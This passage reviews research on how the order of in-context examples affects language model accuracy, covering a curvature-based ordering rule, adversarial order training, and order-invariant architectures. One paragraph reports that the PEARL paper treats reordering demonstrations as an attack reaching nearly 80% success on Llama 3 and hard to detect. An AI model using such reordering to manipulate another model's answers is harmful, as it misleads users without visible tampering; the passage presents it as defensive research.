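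Training a model for reasoning does not necessarily make it less sensitive to the order of examples. In *Order Matters*, Li and colleagues included two small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Their order sensitivity was 3.6 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 2.9 at 7 billion, compared with 1.3 and 1.2 for Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes. The two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output were also more sensitive to the choice of examples, so they may be less stable in general.

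*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* also proposes a rule of its own, which is to arrange the examples so that the subject changes smoothly. The method represents each example, including its solution, as a vector. It treats an order as a path from one vector to the next, and adds up the angles at which the path turns:

total curvature = θ₂ + θ₃ + … + θₙ₋₁

Here θᵢ is the angle between the step into example *i* and the step out of it. Finding the order with the lowest total would take too long, so the method searches for a path with short steps and gentle turns.

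On geometry problems with 64 examples, this raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 75.4% to 80.8%. With 128 examples, the gain was only 0.2 points. The average gain was 1.6 points over all 24 published comparisons, which cover two models, three tasks and four example counts. The baseline was a single original order, so some of the gain may be luck.

A second comparison is better evidence for smoothness. The researchers built another order that also kept similar examples close together but turned sharply between them. The smooth order did better in all 16 comparisons, by 0.2 to 7.7 points.

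None of the memory-based accounts predicts this rule. Reversing a path leaves every angle unchanged, so total curvature is the same whether a given example comes first or last. Testing each smooth order in both directions would show whether position matters in addition to smoothness.

### Making the order irrelevant

Some researchers try to make every order work instead of looking for a good one. Xiang and colleagues do this with their fine-tuning method, and *PEARL* does it by training a model on the orders that harm it most. A second network proposes a damaging order of the demonstrations, and the language model learns to answer correctly despite it. The paper presents reordering as a possible attack, with a success rate of nearly 80% on Llama 3. The attack would be hard to detect because every example in the prompt is still correct. The paper also reports that training on few examples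 and short prompts improved results on longer ones by up to 40%.

This approach does not depend on knowing whether a model favours early or late examples, but it can't guarantee the same answer in every order. *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning* (2026) proves that the architecture of a model called TAIL does guarantee the same output for any order of its demonstrations. TAIL encodes each demonstration without using its position, and the transformer that combines them treats them as a set. A standard language model can't treat the words of ordinary text as a set, because the meaning of a sentence depends on their order.

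One compromise keeps the order of words within examples but limits attention between examples. Bertsch and colleagues divided long lists of examples into blocks and let each example attend only to nearby ones, while the query could still attend to all of them. Accuracy was nearly the same as with full attention, as long as the model could also attend to an attention sink.

Their result is also evidence about the causal mask, because limiting attention to nearby examples cuts most of the indirect routes that, according to the structural theories, favour early examples. Accuracy hardly changed, so these routes probably contribute little to classification with many examples, even if they give early tokens more influence on the output. The blocks do not remove order effects completely, because examples within a block can still affect one another and the query can still attend more to some positions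 than others.
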